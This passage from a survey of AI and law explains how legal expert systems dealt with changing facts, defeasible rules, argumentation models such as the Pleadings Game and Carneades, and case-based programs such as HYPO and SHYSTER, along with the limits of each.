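Many commercial packages for building expert systems offered presumptions without this kind of updating. They arranged knowledge in a hierarchy of categories, so a contract inherited "valid" from the category of contracts, or "not valid" from the narrower category of contracts with minors. If the customer later turned out to be a minor, somebody had to move the contract to the narrower category, and Gordon notes that these packages had no standard method for doing so.

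Correcting a mistake is simpler. If a user replaces a wrong date of birth, the conclusions that depended on the wrong date lose their support. Classical logic allows this because monotonicity only prevents added premises from removing a conclusion, and here the user has taken a premise away.

### Four kinds of change

The complaint that legal expert systems could not cope with changing facts covers several situations. Anna's case is one of **new evidence about the past**. Her parents had been tourists all along, but the official found out late. Classical logic cannot withdraw the earlier conclusion when it rested on a presumption. Negation as failure can, although a program that stores its conclusions also needs a way to find and remove the outdated ones.

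Classical logic can handle facts that change over time. Suppose Peter renounces his British citizenship in 2005. He was a citizen in 1984 and was not one in 2006, and both statements stay true. The program needs only to attach a date to each statement, as the Imperial College team had to do for section 1(3). A program without dates would have to delete "Peter is a citizen", and could not then work out the status of a daughter born in 2003. Morris therefore lists temporal reasoning and defeasibility (the ability to handle rules that hold only until an exception applies) as separate features that a tool for encoding law should have.

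The two can occur together. Suppose an official learns of Peter's renunciation only in 2010. Until then, the program assumes he is still a citizen because it cannot prove otherwise. Once the official enters the renunciation, the answer to whether Peter was a citizen in 2006 changes from yes to no, and the answer for 1984 stays the same.

**Amended law** is mainly a problem of program design. When Parliament replaces a rule, the programmer removes one premise and adds another, which classical logic allows. But the old rule may still govern older events. Section 47, on children whose parents married after the birth, ceased to have effect in 2006, and a program that contained only the current Act could misjudge somebody whose parents married in 1986. Rules therefore need dates, as facts do. Court rulings need different treatment, because a court usually declares what a statute has meant from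 the start. The Supreme Court's 1904 decision that a locomotive was a "car" applied to Johnson's accident in 1900. If a programmer entered such a ruling as an amendment effective from the day of judgment, the program would apply the wrong law to all earlier cases.

**Decisions that people have already acted on** are the hardest of the four. Anna may have received a passport in July, but when the official runs the query in September, the program returns "no" for every date since her birth, as though she had never been a citizen. It is not clear that this is legally correct. Sergot and colleagues thought that the drafters had not anticipated the parents' return, as "there is no provision for it". That is a little unfair, since the words "unless the contrary is shown" must cover parents who turn up within a week. But the section sets no time limit, and it does not specify whether the child loses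 her citizenship on the day the parents are identified or never had it. This matters little for a baby of six months, but if the parents came to light when Anna was thirty, the program would still cancel her citizenship, along with that of any children whose claims depended on hers.

A better logic or inference engine cannot settle what should happen to her. Legal systems handle such cases through rules about decisions, such as deadlines for appeals, limits on reopening a judgment and protection for people who relied on what an official told them. A defendant who finds a decisive witness ten years after losing a lawsuit may have to live with the judgment, even though the court would now decide the other way.

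A programmer could encode rules of this kind by keeping "Anna is a citizen" separate from "an official decided in June that Anna was a citizen" and stating when somebody may revoke the decision. The nationality program did not make this distinction because it worked out people's status without tracking official decisions. An agency paying housing allowances would need to make it, because when the agency corrects a tenant's income figure, it must decide whether the tenant has to repay money already spent on rent.

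## Did logics built for exceptions and conflicts solve the problem?

Negation as failure let the nationality program withdraw an answer, but the programmer had to write each exception into the rule it limited, and two rules with opposite conclusions were still an error. During the 1990s, researchers in AI and law developed logics that keep a general rule separate from its exceptions and allow them to conflict. The program works out which prevails, provided someone has ranked them.

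### Rules that give way

A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger opposing rule applies. A simplified version of the law on contracts with young customers needs three of them:

```
r1: an agreement is binding
r2: an agreement with a minor is not binding
r3: an agreement with a minor for necessaries is binding

r3 outranks r2, and r2 outranks r1
```

Necessaries are things such as food and clothing that the minor actually needs. Suppose a shop sues a customer who has not paid for a winter coat. Each row of the table adds a fact to those above it:

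| New fact | Rules that apply | Is the agreement binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed to buy the coat | r1 | Yes |
| He was 16 | r1, r2 | No |
| He had no other coat and needed one | r1, r2, r3 | Yes |

When the customer proves his age, r1 still applies, so a classical rule base would contain a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The defeasible version draws only the conclusion of the highest-ranking rule.

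A program can sometimes work out the ranking itself. Here r3 has all the conditions of r2 and one more, so it is more specific. Researchers combined this specificity test with two other principles that lawyers use, that later law prevails over earlier law and that higher law prevails over lower law (Bench-Capon, 1995, *Argument in Artificial Intelligence and Law*). These principles can conflict, for instance when an old federal statute contradicts a recent state one.

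### Arguments that attack each other

The same dispute can be described as a set of arguments:

- **A.** The customer agreed to buy the coat, so the agreement is binding.
- **B.** He was 16, so it is not binding.
- **C.** The coat was a necessary, so the rule protecting minors does not apply.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Once C defeats B, A stands again, although nobody has added anything in its favour. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that a program can decide which arguments to accept from the pattern of attacks alone, without examining their content. The most cautious version of his method has three steps:

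1. Accept every argument that has no remaining attacker.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks, and ignore it from then on.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, and leave any other arguments undecided.

In the coat dispute, C has no attacker, so the program accepts it and rejects B. That leaves A without an attacker, so the program accepts A as well. The customer could then add argument D, that he already owned three good coats, so this one was not a necessary. If D attacks C and nothing attacks D, the program accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A, and the shop loses.

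But the shop may reply that the other coats were too thin for winter, so that C and D attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, and the cautious method leaves all four undecided. A bolder method selects the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can answer every attack from outside. There are two such sets, A with C and B with D, and each is a complete case for one side. The program can therefore represent the opposing arguments that Berman and Hafner thought logic could not accommodate, but it cannot choose between them.

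In *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues illustrate several forms of attack on an argument with a dispute over a stolen bicycle that John bought and Mary wants back. Mary's claim to own the bicycle directly contradicts John's. The suspiciously low price of €20 suggests that he did not buy in good faith, which breaks the link between buying the bicycle and owning it without disputing the purchase itself. John's reply that he paid €25 attacks a fact on which Mary's side relied, but it doesn't help him much because €25 is also suspiciously low.

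### The Pleadings Game

Thomas Gordon, whose Oblog system had kept exceptions separate from general rules, went on to write a program that regulates a dispute between two people. *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon 1993) models the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties exchange claims before trial to find out what they disagree about. The program records what each party has claimed, conceded and denied, checks that each move follows the rules, and lists the remaining issues for the court to decide.

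In his main example, Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, and the tanker is security for both loans. Miller has defaulted on both. Which lender gets paid first from the sale of the ship depends partly on whether Smith "perfected" his security interest, meaning he took the steps needed to make it effective. The relevant law is Article Nine of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which US states have enacted, and an invented section of a federal Ship Mortgage Act.

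A player can declare a rule, concede a statement, deny it, or answer it with an argument. The game begins when Smith claims that he perfected his interest and Jones denies it. Smith declares a UCC rule that a lender can perfect an interest in goods by taking possession of them. Applying the rule commits him to claiming that he is a secured lender, that the tanker is the security, that it counts as goods, and that he has possession of it. Jones concedes the first two claims and denies the others.

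Jones then argues that under the Ship Mortgage Act a lender can perfect an interest in a ship only by filing a financing statement. Smith says he has filed one and denies that the Act requires it. He also argues that a ship counts as goods because it is movable, and that the UCC (1972) prevails in any case because it is newer than the Act (1960). Jones replies that federal law outranks state law even when the state law is newer, and Smith concedes this.

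No relevant statements are left to answer, but issues remain, so the game ends in a draw and the dispute goes to trial. The court still has to decide whether Smith has possession, whether he filed, whether the UCC treats movable things as goods, and whether the Act requires filing. But it no longer has to decide which statute prevails. If it finds that the Act requires filing and that Smith did not file, his claim to have perfected the interest fails. If no issues had remained, the program would have named a winner, who would be entitled to judgment without a trial.

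The rules of the game keep the exchange fair and finite. A player may not deny a statement if arguments already on the record show that it follows from his own claims. The rule is limited to the record because checking it is quick, while working out every consequence of a player's claims could take unlimited time. Denying a claim is different from asserting its opposite, so Jones can deny that the tanker is goods and later concede that Smith's argument proves it, while still disputing the rule behind that argument. Each statement gets only one response, and players may argue only about points that still affect the main claim, so neither player can prolong the game indefinitely. The drawback is that a player has to find the best argument at the first attempt.

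Gordon's longer article, also titled *The Pleadings Game* (1994), compares this with real procedure. The old common law apparently set no limit on the number of documents the parties could exchange, but had special names for them only as far as the plaintiff's "surrebutter". Modern American procedure usually stops after the complaint, the answer and a reply. Gordon objects that stopping there leaves no place for new facts that defeat a defence, such as the customer's need for a coat, although exceptions to exceptions are common in law. The article also adds a simple game for the trial, in which the issues found during pleading limit what the judge may decide.

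Article Nine was a fair test of the logic because it settles conflicts between rules in five ways: by authority, by date, by express exceptions, by specificity, and by provisions on the scope of the article. On a brief scan, Gordon found that express exceptions were by far the most common, and that exceptions the reader had to infer from specificity were hard to find. A programmer encoding a statute like this can therefore take much of the ranking of rules from the text.

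Players of Gordon's program had to enter every rule and argument as logical formulas, and a conversation of eight short speeches became about forty typed commands. Bench-Capon noted in 1995 that only Gordon had fully implemented a dialogue game of this kind, and listed how natural the resulting dialogues were as an open question. Gordon tested the program on examples from Article Nine and suggested that law students might learn from playing it.

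### Priorities that are open to argument

*A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning*, by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, also uses a dialogue, but as a way to calculate whether an argument survives every objection that the rules and facts allow. Those rules and facts are fixed in advance, so a program could play both sides.

The proponent opens with an argument for the claim, and the opponent must answer with one that defeats it, which only has to be no weaker than the proponent's. The proponent then needs an argument that defeats the opponent's and is not defeated by it. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player who has no move left loses. A claim is justified if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does. Because the proponent has to meet the stricter requirement, a claim is not justified when the arguments for and against it are equally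 strong.

The ranking of the rules can also be part of the dispute. "The later rule outranks the earlier one" is itself a defeasible rule, and a player can attack it like any other. Suppose Smith and Jones agree that the tanker is goods in Smith's possession, that the Act requires filing, and that Smith never filed. In outline, the game is:

1. Smith argues that he perfected his interest by taking possession, under the UCC.
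2. Jones argues that he did not, because the Act requires filing.
3. Smith argues that the UCC outranks the Act because it is newer.
4. Jones argues that the Act outranks the UCC because it is federal.

Smith's claim is not justified because he has no rule that ranks date above authority. If the rules include a principle that authority outranks date, Jones's argument is justified and defeats Smith's. If the rules don't rank the two principles, Jones can't justify the opposite conclusion either, and the model classes both arguments as merely defensible.

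Gordon's game also lets the parties argue about priorities, and he shows that the wording of a priority rule affects what a party can dispute. Smith's rule that later law prevails contained an exception for higher authority. By using the rule, Smith accepted that authority comes first. If a separate rule had ranked the two principles, Smith could have relied on the date and disputed the ranking.

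Prakken and Sartor's language also has separate symbols for the two kinds of "not" that the Imperial College team had needed for the section on abandoned babies. A programmer could therefore encode the section almost as written.

### Carneades and the burden of proof

A court considers only the arguments that the parties make, and often decides a case because one of them failed to prove something. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, thought that most logics of the previous decade did not account for this. Those logics took a set of statements and calculated which conclusions survived all possible counterarguments, including ones nobody had made. Their own model, Carneades, which they also built as a program, instead evaluates the arguments that the parties have made so far.

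It divides the premises of an argument into types, according to who has to support them:

- An **ordinary premise** needs support from the party who relies on it, even if the other side says nothing.
- An **assumption** holds until the other side questions it, and then needs support.
- An **exception** defeats the argument only if the other side supports it.

Gordon and colleagues illustrate the need for these types with Dutch civil procedure. A plaintiff who says that an offer and an acceptance created a contract must support this claim with evidence, even if the defendant stays silent. Once the plaintiff has produced witness statements, the court must accept factual claims that the defendant does not question. The defendant's silence therefore has different effects at different stages, and Carneades records whether each statement has only been stated, has been questioned, or has been accepted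 or rejected.

A statement in question must meet a standard of proof. The model defines three standards, all of which count only arguments whose premises hold. The lowest, "scintilla of evidence", requires at least one argument in favour. "Best argument" requires an argument in favour that outranks every argument against. "Dialectical validity" requires at least one argument in favour and none against.

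In the coat dispute, the shop's argument has an ordinary premise, that the customer agreed to buy the coat, and an exception, that he was a minor. Suppose he produces a school card giving his age as 16, but the sales clerk remembers him saying he was 19. The court considers the card better evidence than the clerk's memory.

| Standard for proving that he was a minor | Has he met it? | Is the agreement binding? |
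|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Yes | No |
| Best argument | Yes | No |
| Dialectical validity | No | Yes |

The evidence is the same in each row, so the outcome depends on which standard applies. If the court ranked the card and the clerk's memory equally, the customer would also fail under "best argument".

The standard of proof can change as the case proceeds. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence on a point from the burden of persuading the court. A defendant who claims self-defence usually has to produce only some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence. Carneades can represent the first stage with a low standard and the second with a higher one that the other party must meet. Gordon and colleagues say that the leading logics of argument could not express this difference.

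The three standards of proof in Carneades are not claimed to match the ones courts use. "Best argument" is an especially doubtful model of the balance of probabilities because it compares arguments one at a time. If a reliable witness says the customer was 19 and five less reliable ones independently say he was 16, no single argument for 16 outranks the argument for 19. The five together may well be more convincing, but the standard cannot combine them. Carneades also takes the ranking of the arguments as given.

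### What people still had to supply

Someone always had to supply the ranking, and Bench-Capon thought this was a reason not to use non-monotonic logic. A logic is supposed to provide a way to judge arguments by their form. But "all birds fly" has the same form as "all mammals bear live young", and an argument from the first is weaker because many well-known birds can't fly, whereas only a few obscure mammals lay eggs. A program can't rank the two arguments without information about birds and mammals. Bench-Capon preferred to keep the logic classical and compare the arguments in a separate layer above it, as Prakken had recently proposed.

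This makes the design tidier, but the comparison is just as hard in either layer. It is easy when only one of the two statutes is federal, but much harder when the choice is between protecting a teenager from a bad bargain and protecting a shopkeeper who dealt honestly with him. Bench-Capon also quotes Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman's result that any universal method of combining such criteria "must sometimes produce irrational conclusions".

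Vague terms remained as difficult as before. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate, who was legally a minor, for the price of clothes including eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student's father had already supplied him with plenty of suitable clothes. Any of the three systems could represent this as an attack on the claim that the waistcoats were necessaries, but none could work out that a full wardrobe matters, or how full it has to be, without a rule that somebody had entered. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, accept that courts apply such terms by appealing to precedent, purpose and the balance of interests.

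The Pleadings Game made progress on the question of whose reading of the law goes into the program. In 1988 Gordon had suggested that a legal expert system might require its user to confirm each rule before the system applied it. The game gives this power to the opponent, who can deny that a declared rule has legal authority. Two of the issues left for trial in the tanker dispute were about whether a rule had such authority. An expert can still prepare rules in advance, as a textbook author would, but either party can reject them.

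A logic for conflicting arguments works only if both parties know enough law to recognize a doubtful rule. A claimant who faces a benefits program alone has no opponent to point out the program's mistakes and probably doesn't know what to deny. The housing and welfare systems that governments actually used had users like this, and the logic would not have given them the legal help they needed to challenge a rule.

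### How far the methods reached practice

Few of these argument systems became working tools for lawyers. Zeno, a forerunner of Carneades designed for discussing practical decisions, was used in several pilot projects that let citizens debate public issues online. *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken 2007) checked a formal model of court dialogues by reconstructing a real Dutch civil case in it, but the parties did not use the model themselves.

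Defeasible rules have done better than argument games, especially in programming languages for writing legislation as code. Lim, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, describe an experimental language called L4, in which a programmer can mark one rule as "subject to" another or as applying "despite" it, as drafters do. They illustrate it with invented speed limits:

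```
workday:  cars may drive at 90 km/h on a workday
highway:  cars may drive at 130 km/h on a highway,
          despite the workday rule
sports:   sports cars may drive at 320 km/h on a highway,
          subject to the workday rule, despite the highway rule
```

Each of these priorities looks reasonable alone, but together they form a circle when a sports car is on a highway on a workday. The highway rule beats the workday rule, the sports car rule beats the highway rule, and the workday rule beats the sports car rule. L4's translation method detects the circle and stops. It cannot determine which priority is wrong, so the programmer has to change one. Lim and colleagues put the workday rule above both others, which brings the sports car down to 90.

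L4 can then translate the priorities into ordinary conditions. The sports car rule, for example, gets the extra condition that it is not a workday. The Imperial College team did the same thing by hand when they added the condition that the person was not "prevented by 11.2" to a rule. The translated rules are in classical logic, so fast general-purpose software can check them for contradictions. Their conditions can become long and hard to read, but the programmer can keep working with the shorter version that uses priorities. If a court creates a new exception, the programmer adds it to that version and translates again.

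Lim and colleagues mention two related systems. Turnip combines defeasible rules with a logic of obligations and permissions, and researchers have applied it to traffic law. Catala lets programmers write a general rule and its exceptions separately, and they have used it extensively for tax law. A conflict between exceptions may go unnoticed until a taxpayer's facts trigger both, and the program then reports an error instead of a tax bill. For a tax office this is probably better than an arbitrary choice, because an official can look at the case and decide which exception should apply.

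## Could reasoning from past cases settle vague terms?

A lawyer for the Savile Row tailor would have looked for earlier decisions about young customers and their clothes, and argued that this student's waistcoats were much the same. The logics built for exceptions had no way to make such a comparison. Case-based reasoning decides or argues a new case by comparing it with decided ones. In law it was largely the work of Kevin Ashley and his doctoral supervisor at the University of Massachusetts, Edwina Rissland. Their program, HYPO, produced arguments for both sides of trade secret disputes. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, describe it as the first legal program to use actual precedents, since Anne Gardner's contract program had used only typical examples. Bench-Capon (2017) considers it the field's most influential project.

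### Why compare cases?

Legal rules may be incomplete, contradict one another or use undefined terms, yet lawyers still reach reasoned conclusions. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) attribute this to the way lawyers organize much of their expertise around cases. A judge deciding a dispute treats some facts as important and lets some of those outweigh others. The decision is then a reason to decide a later dispute with a similar mix of facts the same way. A program can therefore argue about a vague term without a definition if it can show that the new facts resemble those of a case in which a court applied the term.

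Ashley and Rissland also thought that such disputes seldom have one right answer, so a program should give the competing arguments. Ashley's 1990 book from the project, *Modeling Legal Argument*, shows how to design expert systems that offer reasonable answers on all sides of an issue. Ashley discussed the implications for legal expert systems in a long 1992 article.

James Popple makes a more practical argument in *Legal Expert Systems*. A programmer could turn each court decision into another rule, but the new rules would probably contain vague terms of their own. They would also be of little use to a lawyer, because they would give an answer without showing how the earlier case differs from the present one, and a lawyer has to persuade a court that those differences matter or that they don't.

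### How HYPO represented a case

A company can sue a competitor that misappropriates its trade secrets, but not if it has been careless enough with the information that it is no longer secret. How careless is too careless is a matter of judgement. HYPO held 33 decided cases and described each by its dimensions. A dimension is a kind of fact that strengthens or weakens a claim, and the one about disclosure looks roughly like this:

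```
dimension:   secrets disclosed to outsiders
applies if:  the plaintiff had confidential information
             and disclosed it to somebody
measure:     the number of outsiders told
direction:   more outsiders, weaker claim
```

The user enters the facts of a new dispute, and the program lists the dimensions that apply. It also lists near misses, which are dimensions with some of their conditions met but not all. It then ranks the precedents by what they have in common with the dispute. If shared(A) is the set of dimensions that precedent A shares with it, then:

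```
A is more on point than B  if  shared(B) ⊂ shared(A)
```

So precedent A ranks above precedent B only if it shares with the current case every dimension that B shares and at least one more. If each precedent shares a dimension that the other lacks, neither ranks higher, and the program treats them as two ways to argue the case. Ashley and Rissland avoided giving each dimension a weight, which would have raised the same doubts as certainty factors, but their ranking often leaves two precedents tied.

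### Crown against Kawneer

Ashley and Rissland took their example from a real lawsuit of 1971. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and claimed that Kawneer had used its secrets to make a competing one. Crown had sold its power packs to five shops, told a third party about the design, and let an employee discuss it with Kawneer. The main precedents were:

| | Outsiders told | Did they agree to secrecy? | Who won? |
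|---|---|---|---|
| *Midland-Ross* | 100 | No | Defendant |
| *Yokana* | Several | No | Defendant |
| *Data General* | 6,000 | Yes | Plaintiff |
| Crown's claim | 7 | No | ? |

(Ashley and Rissland give seven outsiders in the printed argument and five in their discussion of it, which apparently counts only the shops.)

Only the disclosure dimension applies fully to Crown's claim. *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* share it, so they are the most on-point precedents, and both favour Kawneer. *Data General* also involves a second dimension, about restrictions on disclosure, which is a near miss here because nobody promised Crown anything. HYPO's argument has three steps:

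1. **Kawneer's point.** Kawneer should win, because the defendants won in *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, where the plaintiffs had also disclosed their secrets to outsiders.
2. **Crown's response.** *Midland-Ross* is different, because that plaintiff told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. In *Data General* the plaintiff told 6,000 and still won.
3. **Kawneer's rebuttal.** *Data General* is different, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secrets.

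The court decided for Kawneer and cited *Midland-Ross*. Ashley and Rissland count this in HYPO's favour, but the court reasoned that selling the power packs made their contents public, even if an engineer would have had to take one apart to learn anything. On that reasoning a single sale might have been enough, and the difference between seven outsiders and 100 would not matter. HYPO found the right precedent for Kawneer, but its dimension gave Crown a response based on that difference, which was unlikely to succeed under the court's reasoning.

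The way HYPO ranks precedents has better support. In a 1966 trade secrets case, the Supreme Court of Missouri relied on *Yokana* because of its "significant parallels" with the dispute, then mentioned other decisions it considered less similar. So at least some judges openly rank precedents by how much they share with the case before them.

### The same dispute with one fact changed

Now suppose that everyone Crown told had agreed to keep the design secret. The dimension about restrictions then applies fully, so *Data General* shares two dimensions with Crown's claim, while *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* still share one. Kawneer can open with the same point as before, but Crown can now respond that *Data General* is closer than either of Kawneer's cases, because the outsiders in those cases had not promised secrecy. Kawneer can no longer use its earlier rebuttal, which depended on the lack of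 such a promise in Crown's case.

HYPO could detect from the two rankings that the balance had shifted towards Crown. It could also suggest such a change, by looking for a precedent that one more fact would bring on point. Law teachers call these invented variations hypotheticals, or "hypos", which gave the program its name. Suggesting them seems the most useful thing the program did for a practising lawyer. Crown's lawyer would know to ask, before spending money on anything else, whether the shops had signed a confidentiality agreement.

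### Joining cases to rules

HYPO had no statute to apply, but most vague terms that trouble a rule base come from statutes. Gardner later described wide agreement that a realistic model of legal reasoning needs both rules and cases. Rissland and her student David Skalak built CABARET to combine them. It dealt with the US tax deduction for a home office, which broadly requires the taxpayer to use part of the home exclusively and regularly as a principal place of business.

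Rissland and colleagues explain that CABARET could switch between rules and cases at any point, and that a set of control rules determined when it did. One important trigger was a rule with all but one of its conditions met. The program then looked for cases to support the argument either that the facts met the remaining condition or that the condition was not really necessary.

Suppose a philosophy lecturer claims a tax deduction for the study at home where she does most of her work. The rules establish that she uses the study exclusively and regularly for work, but because her employer is a college, it is doubtful whether the study is her principal place of business. She can cite *Drucker v. Commissioner* (1983), in which a federal appeals court allowed the deduction to opera musicians who performed at the opera house but practised mainly at home. The tax authority can reply that the opera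 house gave its musicians nowhere to practise, whereas the college gave her an office. The rules have narrowed the dispute to one condition, which both sides can argue from precedent.

GREBE, another program that combined rules and cases, had an unusually good test. Its author, Karl Branting, had an expert grade analyses by the program and by law students without knowing which were which. According to Rissland and colleagues, GREBE's grades compared favourably with the students'. The grades measured the quality of the arguments, which these programs were built to produce, but not whether a court would have agreed.

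### SHYSTER's simpler method

Popple doubted that a program had to choose cases the way a lawyer does. His program, SHYSTER, chose them by arithmetic and then wrote out the similarities and differences as a legal opinion. In *SHYSTER and the Authorization of Copyright Infringement*, Popple (1992) tried it on the word "authorize" in Australia's Copyright Act, which forbids people to authorize an infringement but does not define the term. Courts had needed to decide, for example, whether a university authorized illegal copying by putting photocopiers in its library.

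With a textbook and the published judgments, Popple picked ten leading cases and seven yes-or-no questions. Two of the questions were whether the accused could have prevented the infringement and whether the accused had taken reasonable steps to avoid it. SHYSTER gives each question a weight and adds up the weights of the questions that two cases answer differently:

```
weight of a question = 1 / (p × (1 − p))
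distance between two cases = sum of the weights
                             of the questions they answer differently
```

Here p is the share of leading cases in which the answer is yes. The accused knew of the infringement or had reason to expect it in nine of the ten cases, so that question has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.1), or 11.1. The accused had sold or hired out the means of infringing in four of the ten, so that question has a weight of only 4.17.

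Questions with nearly uniform answers therefore count most, which reverses normal statistical practice. Popple's justification, taken from the earlier Australian program FINDER, is that an expert would have included such a question only because it matters in law. This is plausible for the question of whether the accused took reasonable steps, which judges kept asking even though none of the ten accused had taken any. But because the answers don't vary, the question's weight is infinite, and one more leading case with the answer yes would reduce it to 12.1. It is hard to believe that a single decision could change a question's importance that much.

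The question about reasonable steps is also as vague as the word it is supposed to explain. Popple recognised this and suggested either comparing cases again to decide what counts as reasonable steps or warning that the result depended on the answer. Someone still has to answer this smaller question, though a solicitor might well find it easier than the original one.

Popple tested SHYSTER on four real cases that were not among the ten. In one, a tavern owner had allowed unlicensed performances of music. In the nearest leading cases, at a distance of 4.17, the accused had authorized the infringement. The nearest case with a different result was at 9.26. SHYSTER concluded, as the Federal Court of Australia had, that the owner had authorized the performances. In the other three cases, it agreed with the courts that there was no authorization, so a program that always gave the same answer would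 have got at least one case wrong.

Four right answers are encouraging but not much evidence, since random guessing between two outcomes would get all four right one time in sixteen. Popple had also acted as the legal expert himself. He planned to ask outside experts to describe the same area of law and check whether their versions performed similarly, which would have been a much stronger test.

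I find his two hypothetical problems more informative. A legal expert chose them because their outcomes were too difficult to predict with confidence. For one, SHYSTER found two cases with opposite results at almost the same distance. For the other, it found an exact tie and had to use several secondary measures to break it, which it warns users about when it happens. SHYSTER had trouble with the same problems as the expert, as one would want from an adviser.

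SHYSTER was meant to be half of a larger system. In 2003, Thomas O'Callaghan and colleagues joined it to a rule-based program adapted from MYCIN, without its certainty factors. The rule-based program applied the statute and called SHYSTER whenever it reached a vague term.

### Predicting who wins

Ashley's later programs replaced most dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. He and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students to argue with cases. It had 26 factors, half for each side, and 148 trade secret cases. In a controlled experiment that Rissland and colleagues describe, CATO taught the basic skills as well as an accomplished human instructor did.

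Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley then used an enlarged set of 186 cases to find out whether a program could go beyond arguing and predict the winner. Their method, called issue-based prediction, first divides a trade secret claim into smaller issues, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret and whether the defendant got it by improper means. For each issue, it works as follows:

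1. If all the relevant factors favour one side, predict that this side wins the issue.
2. If they conflict, find past cases with the same conflicting factors. If one side won all of them, predict that side.
3. If the results differ, take the side that won more often and try to explain away the exceptions, for instance by finding a strong factor in them that the new case lacks.
4. If an exception remains unexplained, make no prediction on that issue.

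The program then combines the issues into an overall result. In the second version of Crown's dispute, the factors on secrecy conflict because Crown told outsiders but made them promise to keep quiet. The program would look for earlier plaintiffs who had done both. If most had won, it would check whether those who lost had a further weakness that Crown did not share.

To test the method, Brüninghaus and Ashley hid the result of each case in turn and predicted it from the other 185. They reported in 2003 that just over 91 percent of the predictions were right. Always choosing the side that won more often would have been right less than 60 percent of the time. The program also gave its reasons issue by issue, so a lawyer could disagree with one step without rejecting the rest.

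However, the factors came from published opinions. A judge writes the opinion after deciding the case and naturally dwells on the facts that support the result, so a description taken from it may partly reveal the outcome. A lawyer advising a client before trial has only the client's account and some documents. The test also assumed that a person had already identified the factors. When Brüninghaus and Ashley added SMILE, a program that tried to identify the factors in written descriptions automatically, the predictions became much less accurate.

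### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even 91 percent accuracy doesn't show that a program has learned what makes a claim succeed. In Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment with an invented hospital-visiting benefit, described earlier, neural networks were right about 99 percent of the time while ignoring one or two of the six conditions. The arithmetic behind this result applies to any program that people judge by its score.

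Half of his 2,400 cases satisfied all six conditions. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, each designed to fail one particular condition, and in each group every other condition also failed about half the time. Take a program that knows only one condition and assumes that claimants meet the rest. It correctly rejects the 200 designed to fail that condition and, by luck, about half of the other 1,000. Extending his calculation to the whole set gives:

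| Conditions the program knows | Failing claims it rejects, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 97% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99% |

A program that applied two of the six conditions would score about as well as issue-based prediction did on trade secrets. The table shows that a score of 90 percent or more proves little by itself, although the two tests are too different to compare directly and Brüninghaus and Ashley could inspect the grounds of each prediction.

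The most accurate network did not have the best grounds for its decisions either. Of the three, only the least accurate used age and sex, and it put the gap between men's and women's qualifying ages at fifteen years instead of five. Even after retraining on cases that failed just one condition, a network accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, when the rule said 60 and 65. A program with an excellent score would therefore have paid a woman of 50 who met the other conditions but was not entitled to the money.

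Bench-Capon also tried to recover the rules from a network by running it in reverse to see which facts it associated with a successful claim. Most of the important facts ranked near the top. But two irrelevant facts ranked above the claimant's sex, and the distance to the hospital was missing from the list, because whether a long distance helped the claim depended on whether the patient was staying in the hospital. For a real vague term, such a list might support a lawyer's hunch about which facts matter, but it couldn't replace that hunch.

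### What precedents can settle

HYPO, SHYSTER and issue-based prediction avoid some of this trouble because a person chose the features and can see how the program used them. Their main drawback is that somebody has to read each decision, pick out what mattered and enter it by hand, so misreading a precedent can do as much harm as misreading a statute. This manual work also explains why the programs stayed in such narrow fields as trade secrets, home offices and one word in a copyright statute.

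Even a narrow area of law may have too few cases. Twenty-six factors, each present or absent, allow about 67 million combinations, but issue-based prediction used only 186 cases. Most new disputes will therefore differ in some way from every precedent, and the parties will argue about whether the difference matters.

Precedents can settle some cases without anyone defining "reasonable care". Suppose a court held one shop liable when a customer slipped on milk that had been on the floor for an hour, and cleared another where the milk had been there for ten minutes but the facts were otherwise the same. A customer who slips on two-hour-old milk should win, because her claim is stronger than one that succeeded. A shop with a five-minute-old spill should also win, because its defence is stronger than one that succeeded. But if the milk had been there for forty minutes, each side has a precedent,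 and a program like HYPO can only print both arguments.

When a court decides the forty-minute case, the programmer can add it, and the range of doubtful cases gets smaller. This is much easier than revising a rule of thumb, but it works well only when a single measure is in dispute. If the hour-old spill was in a quiet aisle and the forty-minute one is beside a busy entrance, neither claim is clearly stronger.

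A judge would then probably ask what the duty of care is for, and HYPO had no information about that. Carole Hafner and Donald Berman made this criticism of case-based programs in general. Rissland and colleagues report that, in response, Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor tried to infer from past decisions which values courts had preferred, and to decide new cases consistently with those preferences. For the supermarket, the values might be the safety of customers and the cost of cleaning. The program could then do more than print two arguments. But somebody would first have to decide which values each feature served, and lawyers may disagree about that as readily as about what is reasonable.

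## Why did the systems fall out of favour?

Case-based programs needed somebody to read each decision and enter its features by hand, and rule-based programs needed somebody to write each rule. Ashley (2017), in *Introducing AI & Law and Its Role in Future Legal Practice*, the first chapter of his Cambridge University Press book, counts this cost among three reasons why the field turned away from expert systems:

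1. The techniques that expert systems used for uncertain and incomplete information tended to be ad hoc and unreliable.
2. Acquiring rules by hand was "cumbersome, time-consuming, and expensive". This is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which limited expert systems in law and many other fields.
3. Programs for analysing text could not remove the bottleneck, because they could not yet extract such rules from legal documents.

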